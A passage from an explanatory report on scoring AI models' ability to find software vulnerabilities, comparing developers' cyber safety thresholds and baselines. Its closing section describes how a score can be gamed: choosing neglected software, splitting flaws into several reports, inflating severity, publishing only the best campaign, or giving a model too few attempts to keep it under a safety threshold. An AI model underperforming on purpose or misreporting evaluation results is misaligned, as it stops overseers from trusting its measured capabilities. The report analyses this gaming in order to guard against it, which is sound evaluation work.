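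This ratio counts a trivial crash the same as a takeover, so a developer could raise it by sending only easy fixes. Weighting the fixes by severity would help, but the choice of weights would again be open to dispute. The dollar cost in the original formula is a poor guide for maintainers, because the model's bill hardly matters to a volunteer who isn't paying it.

### Cyber thresholds in safety frameworks

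AI developers' safety frameworks set out the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, found that nearly every company treats discovering zero-days as a major marker. The thresholds below are descriptions rather than scores, and experts decide whether a model fits them.

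| Threshold | Severity | Novelty | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Working remote exploits against well-defended systems | Zero-days | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Working exploits in many hardened critical systems | Zero-days | None |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Severe harm from high-impact attacks | Not mentioned | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Exploitation of high-value vulnerabilities | New vulnerabilities | Other public research and tools |
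| Meta, Cyber 2 | Reliable exploitation of critical flaws in popular, well-secured software | Zero-days | Defenders finding and patching the flaws first |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | – | – |

A model can also reach OpenAI's High level by giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI's September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra gives two ways to reach Critical. A model must either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

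Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, after it had rated predecessors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI based the decision on the exploit benchmarks and on expert tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, not on a count of flaws. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when the user opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several unknown flaws to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. This approach is close to the "worst exploitable flaw" measure. But the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI decided that Astra could do this in "many" systems.

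Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assesses whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI, so a flaw counts in full even if every current model can find it. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk.

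The choice between these baselines matters more than almost any choice of severity weights. If five companies have equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little to the risk from the other four, although the five together may add a great deal. A baseline without generative AI avoids this problem, but it can't show whether withholding one model would make anyone safer. Both comparisons are worth reporting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly does this by committing the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is limited.

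Version 3.4 of that policy, in effect from 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, although the Frontier Model Forum's February comparison included an Anthropic entry for "Cyber Operations" that mentioned new zero-day exploit chains. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

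Anthropic applies a counterfactual test more directly in its safeguards for Claude Fable 5. It tries to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Searching for flaws that other models or tools can already find counts as low-risk, though Anthropic still blocks many such requests as a precaution. In effect, the safeguards use (1 − *p*) to decide what users may do, so Anthropic has to move the boundary whenever a competitor releases a better model.

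No threshold in the table includes a sum of money. Amazon's comes closest to specifying an attacker's budget, since it refers to a "moderately skilled actor", someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. Meta's includes a time constraint. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that needs $100 of computing for each exploit and would be useful to anybody could reach Critical, but so could one that needs $10 million and would be useful mainly to governments. OpenAI reported that Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol, so the company has the data for a threshold that includes cost.

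### How to inflate a score

Once a score affects sales or regulation, developers have reasons to raise it or, near a safety threshold, to lower it. The easiest way to raise it is to choose neglected software. Abandoned programs contain many simple flaws, and the illustrative formula gives each flaw more credit because nobody else is looking and *p* is therefore close to zero. Estimating *p* by running the baseline on the same code, rather than by guessing who might have searched it, removes that extra credit. Weighting flaws by the number of people who use the software would reduce the benefit of finding many flaws in abandoned programs.

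Splitting one flaw into several reports also raises the score. Under the fivefold weights, a high-severity flaw earns up to 25 points, so three reports of it earn up to 75. Counting CVE numbers instead of reports only partly prevents this. At least four findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE numbers each and would be scored twice, including an overflow in the encryption library wolfSSL and a way for FreeBSD users to gain extra privileges. There is no sign that Anthropic split these to look better, and the title of the FreeBSD finding names two separate mistakes. It would be better to count the separate repairs the flaws need.

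Inflating severity raises a score most when the weights rise steeply with severity. If the payroll campaign's author re-rated a single high flaw as critical, the campaign's score would rise from 2.5 to 5.5 and overtake the image campaign's. Readers can partly check for inflation on the dashboard by comparing the ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, where they exist. For the few flaws that decide a ranking, a working exploit is better evidence of severity than any of these ratings.

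Other tricks can't be detected from the findings alone. A developer can run ten campaigns and publish the best, stop a search right after a lucky find, or try several baselines and report the weakest. It can also keep a score below a threshold by giving the model too few attempts. Recording the targets, budget, baseline and weights before the first run guards against this. To keep its targets secret, a developer could publish a hash of the plan, as Anthropic does for individual findings, and reveal the plan once the flaws are fixed. An outside evaluator would still need to check that the developer hadn't registered ten plans and revealed only one.
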